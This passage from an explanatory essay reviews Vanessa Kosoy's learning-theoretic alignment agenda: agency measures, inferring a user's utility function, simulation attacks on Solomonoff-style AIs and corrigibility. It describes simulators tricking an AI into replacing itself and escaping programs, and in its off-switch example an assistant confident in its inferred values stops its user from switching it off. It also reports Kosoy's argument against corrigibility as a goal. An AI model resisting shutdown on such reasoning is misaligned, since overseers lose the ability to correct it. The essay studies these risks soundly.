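Kosoy's model of a limited reasoner is the metacognitive agent. Besides the usual actions and observations, it has an internal interface through which it can run programs and observe their outputs. Ruth's external observations are what she sees of the board, and her external actions are the movements of her hand. She uses the internal interface to work out what happens if she takes the knight, and finds that she loses a rook. A metacognitive agent starts out uncertain about what programs output and learns by running them. What it learns can also change its beliefs about the outside world. Once Ruth knows that taking the knight loses a rook, she also expects her brother to smile if she takes it.

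*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* speculates that this model might fit people, and conscious reasoning in particular. Some of a person's inner life would then count as input and output through the internal interface.

Ruth's policy now covers her thoughts as well as her moves. It specifies which lines she calculates first, how she uses each result, and when she stops thinking and moves. This gives the AI better evidence about her goals. Suppose two players make the same losing move. One checked three replies, found her queen safe each time, and overlooked a fourth. The other looked for a move that would lose her queen and played it. Only the first was trying to win, which the AI couldn't tell from the move alone.

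For this reason, Kosoy describes the resulting measure of agency as far from purely behaviourist. The enormous table that matched Ruth's score under the simple version of ADAM might not match it under a metacognitive version, because the table only stores moves and doesn't do any of her calculations.

The internal computer might also help with the chess master, whose skill added almost nothing to her score because a short brute-force program plays at least as well. If running programs on it takes time, a policy that uses it to search to the end of the game never makes a move, so it is no longer a serious alternative to hers. But this works only if the policy can't do the search outside the internal computer, so the complexity measure must still penalize running time.

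### Which thoughts count

Kosoy requires that the world actually run every computation that an agent supposedly ran on its internal computer. Without this requirement, the AI could attribute any thoughts to the rock in Ruth's garden, and the rock might count as a highly intelligent agent that lies still because it has concluded that this is best.

The bridge transform makes this requirement exact. The set α contains the tables of program outputs that the physical facts do not rule out. Suppose the history the AI attributes to Ruth includes running a program p and getting 63. Kosoy requires every table in α to be consistent with some complete life that begins with this history, so every table must list 63 for p. In FCR, this is what it means for the world to run p. The rock fails the test because it would be no different if its supposed reasoning had a different output.

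Kosoy thinks the condition is necessary but suspects it is too weak, because it doesn't require the computation to cause what the agent supposedly observed. Suppose the assistant silently analyses Ruth's game 20 moves ahead while she picks the same move by instinct. The analysis runs somewhere in the world, but FCR doesn't record where, so the condition lets the AI attribute it to Ruth. The AI would then take her for a much stronger player than she is, and might conclude that she wanted to make her next blunder.

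The AI also needs a rule for reading the internal interface, which tells it which signals in Ruth's brain are requests to run which programs. Kosoy says the agency measure may have to penalise complicated rules. It probably does, because otherwise a contrived rule could turn almost any brain activity into a request for almost any calculation the world happens to run. The power of the internal computer also becomes part of the description, so Ruth's intelligence would depend on how hard computation is for her.

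### Telling a limitation from a preference

Psychologists call people resource-rational if they make the best use of limited mental resources. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, infer such limits from behaviour. In their model, a person maximises

expected utility − α · C − β · M − η · S,

where C measures how far her choices depart from a default, M how far her picture of the world departs from what the evidence supports, and S how much her changing beliefs surprise her. All three are amounts of information. A person with a large α mostly sticks to the default. If β is small and positive, distorting the evidence is cheap, so she comes to expect what she would like to happen. A negative β makes her pessimistic, and a very large one leaves her neutral. If η is large, she dislikes having her beliefs upset and stops collecting evidence early.

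They tested the model on simulated doctors. Half the patients have a disease, and each test is right 70% of the time and costs 1. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 36. By Bayes' rule, two positive tests in a row make the disease about 84% likely, and three make it 93% likely. An unbiased doctor diagnoses the disease only after the third positive test. Two biased doctors diagnose it after the second, one because she overrates the tests (β = 1.25) and the other because she settles for less evidence (η = 75).

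Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that both doctors are rational, so it has to attribute their haste to their values. The true ratio of the loss from a wrong diagnosis to the gain from a right one is −3.6. The method inferred −2.70 for the first doctor and −2.60 for the second, with margins of about 0.3, so both seemed to care too little about mistakes. It couldn't tell the two doctors apart, whereas the bounded model distinguished their biases.

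However, Jarrett and colleagues gave the bounded model the correct utility function, so it had to infer only the limits. They say some such assumption is unavoidable, because behaviour alone doesn't determine anything useful. COSI has to infer both the utility function and the limits. It would have at least three explanations for a doctor who stops after two tests: she overrates the tests, she dislikes surprises, or she doesn't mind mistakes much. The metacognitive model might help, since a doctor who overrates the tests would calculate a probability well above 84%.

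Jarrett and colleagues also applied their method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. The inferred β was 3.86 for all patients, which indicates some optimism. It was about 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75, so the clinicians seemed close to neutral with these groups. This agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk. But the researchers chose the rewards, including a gain of 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty, and other rewards might have produced other biases. They present the numbers as an "as-if" description of the clinicians, not a claim about how they thought.

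COSI would need more detail than this model provides. A limit expressed in bits can show that Ruth plays imprecisely, but not which threat she overlooked. Kosoy's model would specify the calculation she left out, but the AI would then have to search far more explanations.

### How an AI could outdo a perfect user

Even an exact account of Ruth's limits doesn't remove the central difficulty of superimitation. The AI can expect to recover a utility function exactly only from a perfect agent, whom it can't improve on. With anyone else, its errors about the utility function may cancel the gain from optimising better. Suppose Ruth's own plans achieve 60 out of a possible 100 by her real utility function. An AI that optimises a slightly wrong function very well might achieve 80 by the real one, or 40.

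A perfect agent is perfect only given the information and equipment she has, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* looks for an advantage that the AI could have even over a perfect user.

One possibility is to give the AI more actions or observations. In the umbrella example, Ruth expects rain with a probability of 30%, so her best choice is to take the umbrella, for a utility of 8. An AI with a perfect rain radar would leave it at home on dry days and take it on wet ones, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The AI does better by Ruth's own utility function even though she made no mistake.

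In the simplest version, the AI applies Ruth's utility function to its own translated experience. Kosoy's objection to that version holds here too, because the AI with the radar would try to arrive dry itself while Ruth got soaked.

The AI could instead act alongside Ruth. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a person and a robot act together to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. Here, though, the AI has Ruth's full policy from the start. It checks the radar and hands her the umbrella when she needs it, which keeps her dry. But if her utility function depends only on what she observes, the AI might still build her an experience machine. Kosoy adds that it's unclear how anyone could build an AI that observes everything a person observes.

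A utility function over computations, as in FCR, would in principle stop the AI from serving Ruth's experiences instead of the world. Kosoy would still be disappointed if the AI's only advantage were better inputs and outputs. The AI in the example can't improve on Ruth at all without the radar. Kosoy wants the AI to be superhuman through greater "cognitive power" too, and warns that a system without this might be very uncompetitive.

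The mechanism she prefers gives the AI a better internal computer, which runs programs faster than Ruth's or runs programs that Ruth's can't. At the chessboard, the AI has the same pieces and the same goal as Ruth but looks 20 moves ahead. This resembles the first mechanism, because a computer is formally one more channel for input and output, but it is a better model of being cleverer.

Kosoy expects the mathematics to focus on the limit in which both agents can run every computation, with the AI approaching that limit faster. This suggests an answer to the central difficulty. If Ruth's program would play perfectly with an unlimited internal computer, the AI could infer her goal from what she would do in the limit, while still being closer to that limit than she is at any actual time.

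But someone would have to show that Ruth's program specifies sensible behaviour after answers that her brain could never produce. A policy covers histories that never occur, but neither evolution nor experience has tested Ruth's responses to them. More computing power also wouldn't resolve the smoker's conflict between Sunday and Wednesday.

### What the AI can't calculate

Kolmogorov complexity appears in almost every step of COSI, and no program can calculate it for every string. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program might be ten thousand bits long, so the string it prints would have a complexity of at most about ten thousand bits, a contradiction. The Solomonoff prior is also uncomputable.

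An obvious response is to limit how long each program may run, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior. This usually makes the agent computable but still far too slow, because there are 2ⁿ programs of n bits to consider, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. There may be no general way to avoid this search. An encrypted file looks random, but if the original text is simple, the file has a short description consisting of the text, the key and the encryption program. A fast method for finding such descriptions would threaten encryption, and Kosoy cites research that connects the difficulty of finding them to the existence of one-way functions, on which cryptography depends.

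Planning is also hard. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning describes a world as a list of states, with a probability for each transition after each action. Algorithms can learn such a world and plan well in it in time polynomial in the number of states, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that number. But if Ruth's house contains 100 objects that can each be in one of two places, it has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

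These algorithms also usually assume that every mistake is reversible. Kosoy calls irreversible mistakes traps, and breaking Ruth's only photograph of her grandmother would be one. If the world may contain traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, so almost certainly no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general. This is true even if the AI has only a few hypotheses, each with few states and no randomness.

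### Looking for a rich but tractable prior

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior, with four properties.

- Hypotheses that are simpler to describe get more weight.
- The hypotheses are rich enough to model the real world.
- For each hypothesis, the AI can find a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time.
- If there are no traps, a practical algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true without losing too much utility on the way.

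AIXI's prior has the first two properties. The priors for small lists of states have the third and fourth but usually lack the others.

Kosoy's main idea is to describe hypotheses in a language that can build large worlds from small parts but can't express arbitrary programs. If the 100 objects in Ruth's house don't affect one another, the AI can solve 100 problems with two states each instead of one problem with 2¹⁰⁰ states. One candidate language has an operation that combines parts that don't interact and another that arranges processes on different timescales in a hierarchy. The AI can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. However, most things in a real house do interact, and Kosoy lists adding more operations as future work.

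She also thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. She gives this direction lower priority because many academics already study it and a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable.

The fourth property needs a careful definition, because some simple worlds take a very long time to learn. Suppose the AI gets a reward only after typing a 20-bit password. This world has a short description, but the AI needs about half a million attempts on average, and each extra bit doubles that number. Kosoy proposes separating the structure in a hypothesis from its random details. The AI would then be required to learn the structure quickly, while finding the password would count as luck.

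Another approach is for the AI to use metacognition. It could hold the single short hypothesis that the world is a sample from the Solomonoff prior, rather than listing the programs in that prior. Its only remaining ignorance would be about what programs output, which it could reduce by running them. As it ran more of them, its plans would approach those of an ideal reasoner. If running programs is mostly harmless, it could also do much of its experimenting on its own computer instead of among Ruth's photographs.

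Logical induction is an existing theory of how a program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. Kosoy says it doesn't do what she needs, because its guarantees concern beliefs instead of success in reaching goals, and they hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas a metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run. She has since written a more exact learning criterion for such an agent, which has one module to run computational experiments, another to choose them and a third to act in the world. Somebody still has to find an algorithm that meets this criterion.

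### What has been proved

Some of the theorems concern learning with the set-valued hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism. Learning is usually measured by regret, which here is the utility the agent loses compared with an agent that knows the true hypothesis from the start. For example, if knowing the true hypothesis guarantees a utility of 8 a day and the agent collects 740 in its first 100 days, its regret is 800 − 740 = 60. If regret grows more slowly than the number of days, the average regret per day goes to zero.

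In later comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reports that Appel extended a nearly universal theory of regret bounds to the infra-Bayesian case. The work appeared in 2025 with Appel as first author. It presents a framework for robust decision-making in which each model assigns a convex set of probability distributions to each decision. This partly answers the complaint that infra-Bayesian agents had few proven properties. However, regret bounds only limit how much an agent loses while learning, so they don't ensure that it can run on limited computing power.

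In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a learner that may predict several outcomes at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual outcome and no outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, Ruth may have tea or coffee on weekdays but only coffee on Sundays. Then "tea or coffee" is a correct prediction on a Monday but a wrong one on a Sunday, even though she has coffee, because the true hypothesis rules out tea that day.

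For every class of hypotheses, the lowest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds stays constant, grows like √N, or grows like N, apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, that means a few mistakes, about 100, or about 10,000. This theorem doesn't supply a class that is both rich and fast to learn.

The results closest to a tractable Occam's razor come from three articles about predicting sequences. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) observes that deep learning predicts text extremely well but has few strong guarantees. Many older methods have guarantees and run fast, but can predict only very simple deterministic sequences, such as periodic ones.

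Her predictor replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a measure from file compression. It splits a sequence into pieces, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier. For example, "abcabcabd" splits into a, b, c, abcab and d, so its complexity is 5. (A copy may overlap its source.)

To predict the next symbol, the program finds every earlier place where the current piece has occurred and takes a vote. Suppose the piece so far is "ab", which has occurred eight times before, followed five times by a and three times by c. The program predicts a. If the next symbol is c, it drops the five places that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the voters, so a piece can cause at most log₂ n mistakes in a sequence of length n, plus one for its first symbol. With m pieces, the total is at most

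m · (1 + log₂ n).

A sequence of a million symbols with 30 pieces therefore causes at most about 630 mistakes. The program stores only the list of pieces and works directly on that compressed form. According to Kosoy, AI systems wrote most of the article from her notes, which didn't contain all the proof details, and she then checked the text. But this argument is short enough to check by hand.

The next two articles are about measures that capture more patterns. In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) considers sequences in which a small machine can work out any symbol by reading the digits of its position from last to first. In one famous example, the symbol is 0 if the position has an even number of 1s in binary and 1 otherwise. A machine with two states can compute it. The article gives a predictor for such sequences that makes few mistakes and needs little memory. For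 a richer measure, which also covers copying between evenly spaced symbols, it gives a polynomial-time predictor that makes few mistakes but has no useful limit on its memory use.

In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) gets a faster predictor with a small memory by restricting the patterns again. Whether predicting richer patterns must take more computing resources is still an open problem.

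Kosoy calls these measures candidate tractable analogues of Kolmogorov complexity, and expects ADAM to need such a replacement eventually. They are much weaker than Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a search for repeated pieces finds almost nothing in them. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If 1% of a million symbols are random errors, they may add 10,000 pieces, which raises the limit on mistakes above 200,000. Ruth slips more than 1% of the time. Her policy also branches with everything that might happen to her, whereas these predictors read a single fixed sequence.

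The predictors also take no actions, so they don't have to plan or avoid traps. These theorems don't provide the prior over hypotheses about programs and physical states that COSI would need, or fast ways to approximate the bridge transform, find Ruth, infer her utility function and plan to maximize it. In 2023, Kosoy expected the first rigorous models of COSI to ignore limits on computing power almost entirely, and later ones to allow only polynomial memory and then only polynomial time. COSI had not reached the first of these stages by then.

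## Choosing a policy, and the guarantee that is hoped for

An AI that could do all these calculations would have a user and a utility function for each hypothesis. It would still need a single policy, because it wouldn't know which hypothesis is true.

### Combining the possible users

The five-step version of COSI adds up the users' expected utilities:

π₀ = argmax_π Σ_Θ ζ(Θ) · E_Θ,π[U_Θ],

where Θ runs over the hypotheses with exactly one user, ζ(Θ) is the AI's prior weight for Θ, and U_Θ is the utility function of the user in Θ.

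Leaving a hypothesis out of the sum means planning as though it were impossible. This does no harm if the hypothesis contains no user, since there is nobody to serve, but it is riskier if the hypothesis contains several users. For example, if the assistant gives 20% probability to a hypothesis in which Ruth's cat counts as a second user, leaving it out means ignoring whatever the plan would do to Ruth in that world.

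Kosoy's objection to the sum, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is that it doesn't facilitate acausal trade. This is cooperation between agents who can't communicate or affect each other, where each does her part because she expects the other to do the same. Here the trading partners are the possible users in different hypotheses. Kosoy suggests that the AI also infer each user's prior and then work out a Nash bargain between them, with π₀ as the fallback. A Nash bargain maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback,

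∏ᵢ (Eᵢ[Uᵢ | π] − Eᵢ[Uᵢ | π₀]),

among the policies that leave nobody worse off. Eᵢ is the expectation under user i's own prior, which also covers worlds where somebody else is the user.

Suppose the assistant has money to spend and considers two worlds equally likely. In world 1 its user is Ruth₁, who wants to prevent malaria. In world 2 its user is Ruth₂, who wants more trees. The money would prevent 4,000 cases of malaria or plant 10,000 trees in world 1, and prevent 10,000 cases or plant 4,000 trees in world 2. Each woman scores one point for every thousand of what she wants, whichever world it happens in, and also considers the two worlds equally likely. The assistant will learn which world it is in before spending anything, so its policy can spend the money differently in each.

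| Policy | Weighted sum | Ruth₁ expects | Ruth₂ expects | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria in world 1, trees in world 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Trees in world 1, malaria in world 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Malaria in both | 2 | 7 | 0 | Ruth₂ refuses |

The weighted sum counts Ruth₁'s utility only in world 1 and Ruth₂'s only in world 2, so it selects the policy in the top row. With that policy as the fallback, both women gain three points by swapping, and the bargain selects the policy in the middle row.

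The swap works only because each woman cares about what happens in the other's world. If neither did, bargaining would change nothing, because the fallback would already have the highest weighted sum and any policy better for one woman would be worse for the other.

If world 1 is the real one, the assistant plants trees that Ruth₁ doesn't want, to keep her side of a bargain with a woman who doesn't exist. Many users in her position would probably be annoyed. Ruth₁ would have accepted the bargain before she knew which world she lived in, but she may have known that all her life. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should still honour it.

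Bargaining also doesn't fully solve the problem of scale. If we multiply all of Ruth₂'s scores by ten, every product in the last column grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. But the fallback comes from the weighted sum, so the multiplication can change the fallback.

For PreDCA, Kosoy had suggested two other methods. The AI could normalise the utility functions somehow and add them up, or it could hold a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its prior. The voting rule she named, maximal lotteries, compares the policies in pairs. If one policy beats every other, it wins. Otherwise the rule picks a policy at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would be expected to beat the result.

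A vote needs no common scale, but it ignores how much the users care. In the coffee and tea example, the hypothesis with 70% of the weight ranks coffee first, asking second and tea last. Coffee therefore beats both alternatives by 70 to 30, and the assistant serves it without asking, whereas under the weighted sum the assistant would ask first.

### Whose beliefs the AI should use

Kosoy wants to eventually prove that an AI of this kind is aligned, so she needs a definition of "aligned". Her proposal, Criterion A, is that the AI should approximately maximise the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs.

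When Ruth decides which AI to switch on, she can judge the candidates only by what she believes. If she knew of a more accurate set of beliefs than her own, she would already have adopted it. So the AI she can recognise as an improvement is one that starts from her beliefs and then sees more evidence or calculates further.

In the umbrella example, Ruth thinks the chance of rain is 30%, and on her own she takes the umbrella, for an expected utility of 8. Suppose an assistant shares this belief and has a rain radar that is right 90% of the time. When the radar predicts rain, the assistant raises its estimate to 79% and hands her the umbrella. When the radar predicts dry weather, the estimate falls to about 5% and she goes without it. By Ruth's beliefs, this gives an expected utility of about 9. Another assistant has the same radar but starts from a 1% chance of rain. Even when the radar predicts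 rain, this assistant's estimate rises to only 8%, so it never hands her the umbrella. By Ruth's beliefs, the expected utility is then 7, less than the 8 she gets without help.

The criterion has a drawback if Ruth's beliefs are dogmatic. An AI that starts from her prior can correct any false belief that she would give up after seeing enough evidence. But if she gives zero probability to something true, the AI will too, however much evidence it sees.

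Kosoy divides the criterion into two parts. Axiological alignment means having the right utility function, and is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. Epistemic alignment means having the right beliefs. It is related to inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that training doesn't produce an optimiser with its own goals inside the AI. If the AI's starting beliefs are too far from Ruth's, it may settle on a model (in learning theory, a hypothesis) that she would never have accepted, and that model may contain an agent with its own plans. Kosoy therefore argues that epistemic alignment implies inner alignment.

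The weighted sum in step 5 uses the AI's prior, whereas Criterion A uses Ruth's. Kosoy expects the difference to be comparable to a change of programming language in the Solomonoff prior. If the AI can recover from every mistake, it can overcome such a difference by learning. If some mistakes are irreversible, it might make one before the evidence has corrected for the difference. She thinks this matters, though perhaps not critically, and that COSI may have to make more use of the prior it infers for the user.

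### Why simulators could fool an observer-centred AI

The main threat to epistemic alignment is that an AI using something like the Solomonoff prior may become convinced that it lives in a simulation, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued. Kosoy admitted on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that this argument sounds absurd, but said she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

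A Cartesian AI needs hypotheses that predict its own observations. Suppose the true laws of physics take 300 bits to describe, and another 200 bits are needed to locate the AI's camera and turn the particles around it into pixels. The true hypothesis then takes 500 bits. Suppose also that there is another universe, with laws that also take 300 bits, whose inhabitants want to influence ours. They know we are building a powerful AI, so they simulate it and write its observations somewhere very easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. If finding and reading those spins takes only 100 bits, their hypothesis takes 400 bits.

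Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the evidence doesn't favor either, and the simulation hypothesis's 100-bit advantage makes it 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. It also explains why the AI is this particular machine, which the ordinary-universe hypothesis doesn't, because this machine is the one worth attacking.

The simulators now control what the AI expects to see. They can predict everything correctly for years and then make one false prediction, such as that something horrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a program they have chosen. The simulation hypothesis is refuted once it becomes clear that nothing horrible was going to happen, but by then the AI has replaced itself. Filan pointed out that the simulators could also threaten disaster if the AI departs from a fixed list of instructions, a threat that an always obedient AI would never test.

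According to Kosoy, an AI that only makes predictions isn't safe either, because the simulators can make it output whichever prediction would lead people to do something irreversible.

All this depends on an AI that evaluates entire universes. A practical AI couldn't calculate what happens in a whole universe, but it might reason about what simulators would want, so it is hard to say how much of the threat applies to a practical AI.

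### From a filter to an agreement theorem

In FCR, neither hypothesis needs extra bits to locate the camera, so the 100-bit gap in the example disappears. Kosoy told Filan that some Cartesian agents might get part of this benefit by discovering physicalism for themselves. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code, and AIXI's is infinitely long. An agent with a powerful enough internal computer might be able to run a short version of itself and refer to that.

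But FCR doesn't rule out simulators altogether. A universe with simpler laws than ours may still contain somebody who simulates the AI.

PreDCA dealt with them by discarding every hypothesis in which a precursor of the AI looks malign. Kosoy argued that this would cover inner alignment in general. An AI that plans with a model first learns the model, then calculates a policy from it. She suspected that the calculation can't create a new optimiser, since it involves no learning, so any harmful optimiser must come from a hypothesis. In FCR, a plausible hypothesis containing such an optimiser must look like a malign simulation. She added that many modern systems don't separate learning from planning so neatly. For instance, if a network learns to estimate how good each situation is, we have to treat those estimates as part of the hypothesis.

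The filter has to be very good if the malign hypotheses start with a large advantage. Suppose they have 99.9% of the weight and the filter removes 99% of them. The remaining ones still outweigh the honest hypotheses by about ten to one. If the odds were 10³⁰ to one, no imaginable classifier could separate humans from non-humans accurately enough. PreDCA's filter therefore needs FCR to remove most of the simulators' advantage first.

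COSI has a simpler filter against simulators who are in a tighter causal loop with the AI than Ruth is. Kosoy would count every agent within a certain threshold as a user, not just the closest one. A hypothesis that contains both Ruth and a simulator close enough to replace her would then have two users, and the AI would discard it. Kosoy acknowledged that this is still filtering, though less complex than before.

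Kosoy's larger hope is that the AI and Ruth would come to believe the same things, which would leave the simulators nothing to exploit. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior and know each other's conclusions can't end up with different ones. His result doesn't help Cartesian agents, because each has a prior about its own observations. Even if two such priors look identical on paper, "the next thing I see" refers to something different in each. FCR agents state their hypotheses without reference to themselves, so Kosoy proposes the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, that two FCR agents will converge to similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start from similar priors and share most of their evidence. FCR has no general rule for updating beliefs, so "beliefs" here means something we could infer from the agents' behavior.

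Her argument for it uses Alice, who is very influential, and Bob, who isn't. If both are Cartesian agents, Alice has good reason to suspect she is in a simulation, because simulators would gain a lot by fooling her, while Bob has much less reason. Even if both come to believe in simulators, they will usually believe in different ones, Alice in simulators interested in her point of view and Bob in simulators interested in his.

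Suppose instead that they are FCR agents and that Alice watches Bob closely. Anyone who simulates what Alice sees must then simulate Bob too. An FCR agent doesn't care where or why a world runs its program, so Bob expects to find himself in the simulation made for Alice, and he and Alice give it about the same probability. In COSI, the AI takes Alice's place and Ruth takes Bob's. Any simulation hypothesis that convinced the AI would also convince Ruth, if she reasoned well enough, and she would still be the user in that simulation.

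Ruth and the AI could agree and both be wrong. If a simulation were the simplest explanation of everything they had seen, both would believe it, and the AI might give in to the simulators' threats. That AI would be aligned under Criterion A, because giving in would also be the best choice given Ruth's own beliefs. The conjecture would rule out an AI that gives in when Ruth has no reason to.

Kosoy herself objects that the simulators may need only a crude simulation of Ruth, good enough to fool the AI but too crude for her to regard as herself. Bob's half of the argument then fails, since he doesn't expect to be in a simulation that contains only a crude version of him. The filter may also fail, because if the crude version doesn't count as an agent, the simulator is the only user left.

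She replies that the sketch can't be very crude, because the AI must be unable to distinguish it from the real Ruth. She adds that the test for agents could accept rough versions of people, so the hypothesis would again have two users and the AI would discard it. But a looser test also makes the AI more likely to discard true hypotheses. A simulator might also remove himself from the loop and leave only the sketch, with slightly different wishes from Ruth's. The hypothesis would then have one user and pass the filter.

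The guarantee may also be circular. When Kosoy first sketched the agreement theorem for PreDCA, she wasn't sure whether the two agents would also need similar utility functions. If so, the theorem would have to assume what it is meant to guarantee, that the AI ends up with Ruth's utility function. She thought this might make the theorem a useless tautology, or that there might be a way out like the one Löb's theorem provides in game theory. There, two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will, which looks circular, yet Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. The 2023 version of the conjecture doesn't mention utility functions, but until someone proves it, we don't know which assumptions it needs. Applying it to Ruth also requires her to be at least approximately an FCR agent, which is as doubtful here as it was for inferring her utility function.

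### Harmful optimisers outside the hypotheses

A reader of the PreDCA proposal asked whether every harmful optimiser has to be inside a hypothesis. In an AI that checked all hypotheses one by one, an optimiser could not exist anywhere else. But a practical AI would use complicated shortcuts to decide which hypotheses to keep, and an optimiser might develop in those. It could then favour hypotheses in which the AI's model of Ruth is slightly wrong in a way that suits the optimiser. Because the AI's model of her will always be slightly wrong, the optimiser would always have some error to exploit.

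Kosoy rejected the premise. The AI she has in mind would use an algorithm whose convergence to the correct hypothesis with high probability is a proven, or at least well-supported, mathematical fact, rather than a collection of shortcuts that seem to work. Researchers have shown such convergence for some simpler learning algorithms. She also hoped that the agreement theorem would exclude bad hypotheses completely, leaving none for an optimiser to select. The reader accepted this and said he had not appreciated how much the proposal was meant to rely on mathematical guarantees.

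In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes describes Kosoy's approach as proving that an AI will score well on a carefully chosen objective, and inferring from this that it is safe. For example, an AI that seized its own off switch would score badly, so a proof that it scores well implies that it won't seize the switch. Byrnes couldn't point to a flaw in this reasoning, but he found it suspiciously easy, given how hard the problem looks for every realistic algorithm he has considered.

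Kosoy answered with a comparison to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers all possible attacks without going through them one at a time, as long as its assumptions hold, though finding such a proof takes a lot of work.

Byrnes expects that a powerful AI will have to improve its model of the world by planning, for instance by deciding what to think about next. Its learning process would then contain something that pursues goals, and he doubts that anyone could prove that the process performs well without first showing that those goals are the right ones. If he is right, the theorem Kosoy wants may exist, but most of its proof will be about the failures that the theorem was supposed to make irrelevant. Kosoy makes no strong claim about how the algorithm works inside, only that a bound on its losses is useful to require. She also accepts that researchers understand deep learning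 too poorly to prove much about it. So they mostly disagree about how hard the proof will be. For systems like today's, Byrnes's expectation seems the safer assumption.

Even a correct proof covers only what the mathematical model includes. Kosoy points out that a secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses his birthday as his password. A model of an AI can easily leave out the physical effects of running a program. A program might exploit a hardware fault, or contain a simulated agent that escapes onto the internet. If the AI is certain that calculations are harmless, it won't take precautions against these effects.

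One remedy is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so that a program can't tell what it is running on, but this is far too slow here. Kosoy would rather give the AI realistic beliefs about the danger, because an AI that overestimates the danger of running programs never learns anything, and one that underestimates it takes foolish risks. If one program in a million is dangerous, an AI that runs ten million should expect to run about ten dangerous ones. The engineers could make this easier by securing the hardware, and Kosoy suggests changing the exact code at random each time, so that an attack that needs precise instructions usually fails. Her argument assumes that the danger comes from the programs the AI chooses to run, and that its central processor isn't itself capable of such an attack.

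### Whether anyone could correct it

Suppose Ruth notices that something is wrong and reaches for the off switch. The assistant is 99% sure that it has inferred her utility function correctly. Switching it off would lower her utility by 5 points if the inference is right, because the work stays undone, and would prevent a loss of 100 points if the inference is wrong. The expected value of letting her do it is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 5 = −3.95, so the assistant stops her. If it were only 90% sure, the expected value would be +5.5, and it would let her.

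Kosoy calls this the "inherent incorrigibility" of PreDCA and listed it among her main concerns. Ruth's attempt to reach the switch is evidence that should make the assistant less sure. But it can only affect questions that the assistant's hypotheses leave open. If the engineers wrote a bad definition of "user" and it picks out somebody else, the assistant may be right about what that person wants. Ruth's protests then count only as far as that person cares about her.

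Researchers call an AI corrigible if it doesn't resist when its designers modify it or switch it off. Kosoy thinks corrigibility is the wrong goal. Designers want to modify an AI because they made a mistake in building it, and she asks why a mistake that ruined its alignment wouldn't also ruin its corrigibility. To make progress, designers must assume that some parts of the design are free of mistakes, and she thinks "corrigible" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which parts. She also considers corrigibility neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI could in theory be right to resist modification, though she calls resistance an enormous red flag in practice. And a corrigible AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed that it needed correcting. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she describes the concept as not especially natural, and therefore hard to formalise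 and build.

Kosoy is right that corrigibility needs some assumptions, but it may need fewer than COSI does. A working off switch requires designers to get one mechanism right, while COSI requires them to get the bridge transform, the agency measure, the definition of the user and the inference of the user's values right, and they may have no second attempt. Kosoy suggested that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger, since people could look for mistakes before the AI became too confident to be corrected.

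She has also proposed a weaker property that she thinks might be feasible. The Hippocratic principle, from March 2021, requires that the AI shouldn't make things worse than if the user had handled them on her own, in expectation with respect to the user's beliefs. Formally, at every time T when we might measure the outcome,

E over υ ∼ ζ of max(0, V_user − V_AI) ≤ ε,

where υ is a possible universe drawn from the AI's prior ζ. V_user is the expected value of the outcome at time T, by the user's standards in that universe, if she acts alone, and V_AI is the expected value if the AI acts. The maximum with zero stops gains in one universe from making up for losses in another. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, and a plan leaves Ruth 10 points better off in one and 2 points worse off in the other. On average she gains 4, but the left side of the inequality is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the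 plan is forbidden if ε is 0.1.

Kosoy also outlined a protocol that meets this condition. Ruth and the AI share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either types something or lets her type. She regularly reports her estimated chances of having succeeded or failed at her task after an hour, a day and so on. The AI learns what she tends to do and how her reports change afterwards. It can't simply do whatever leads to the most optimistic report, because the easiest way to get one might be to deceive her.

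Instead it uses quantilisation, which Byrnes explains with an example. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that she will do something disastrous in the next hour if she works alone. The AI draws five samples from its model of what she might do in that hour and follows the one that should lead to the best report. Even if it always mistook the disastrous option for the best one, the chance of disaster would be at most 5%. In the other 95% of cases, it probably does better than she would have. When it can show that the advantage outweighs the risk, it takes the keyboard for an hour, then starts again.

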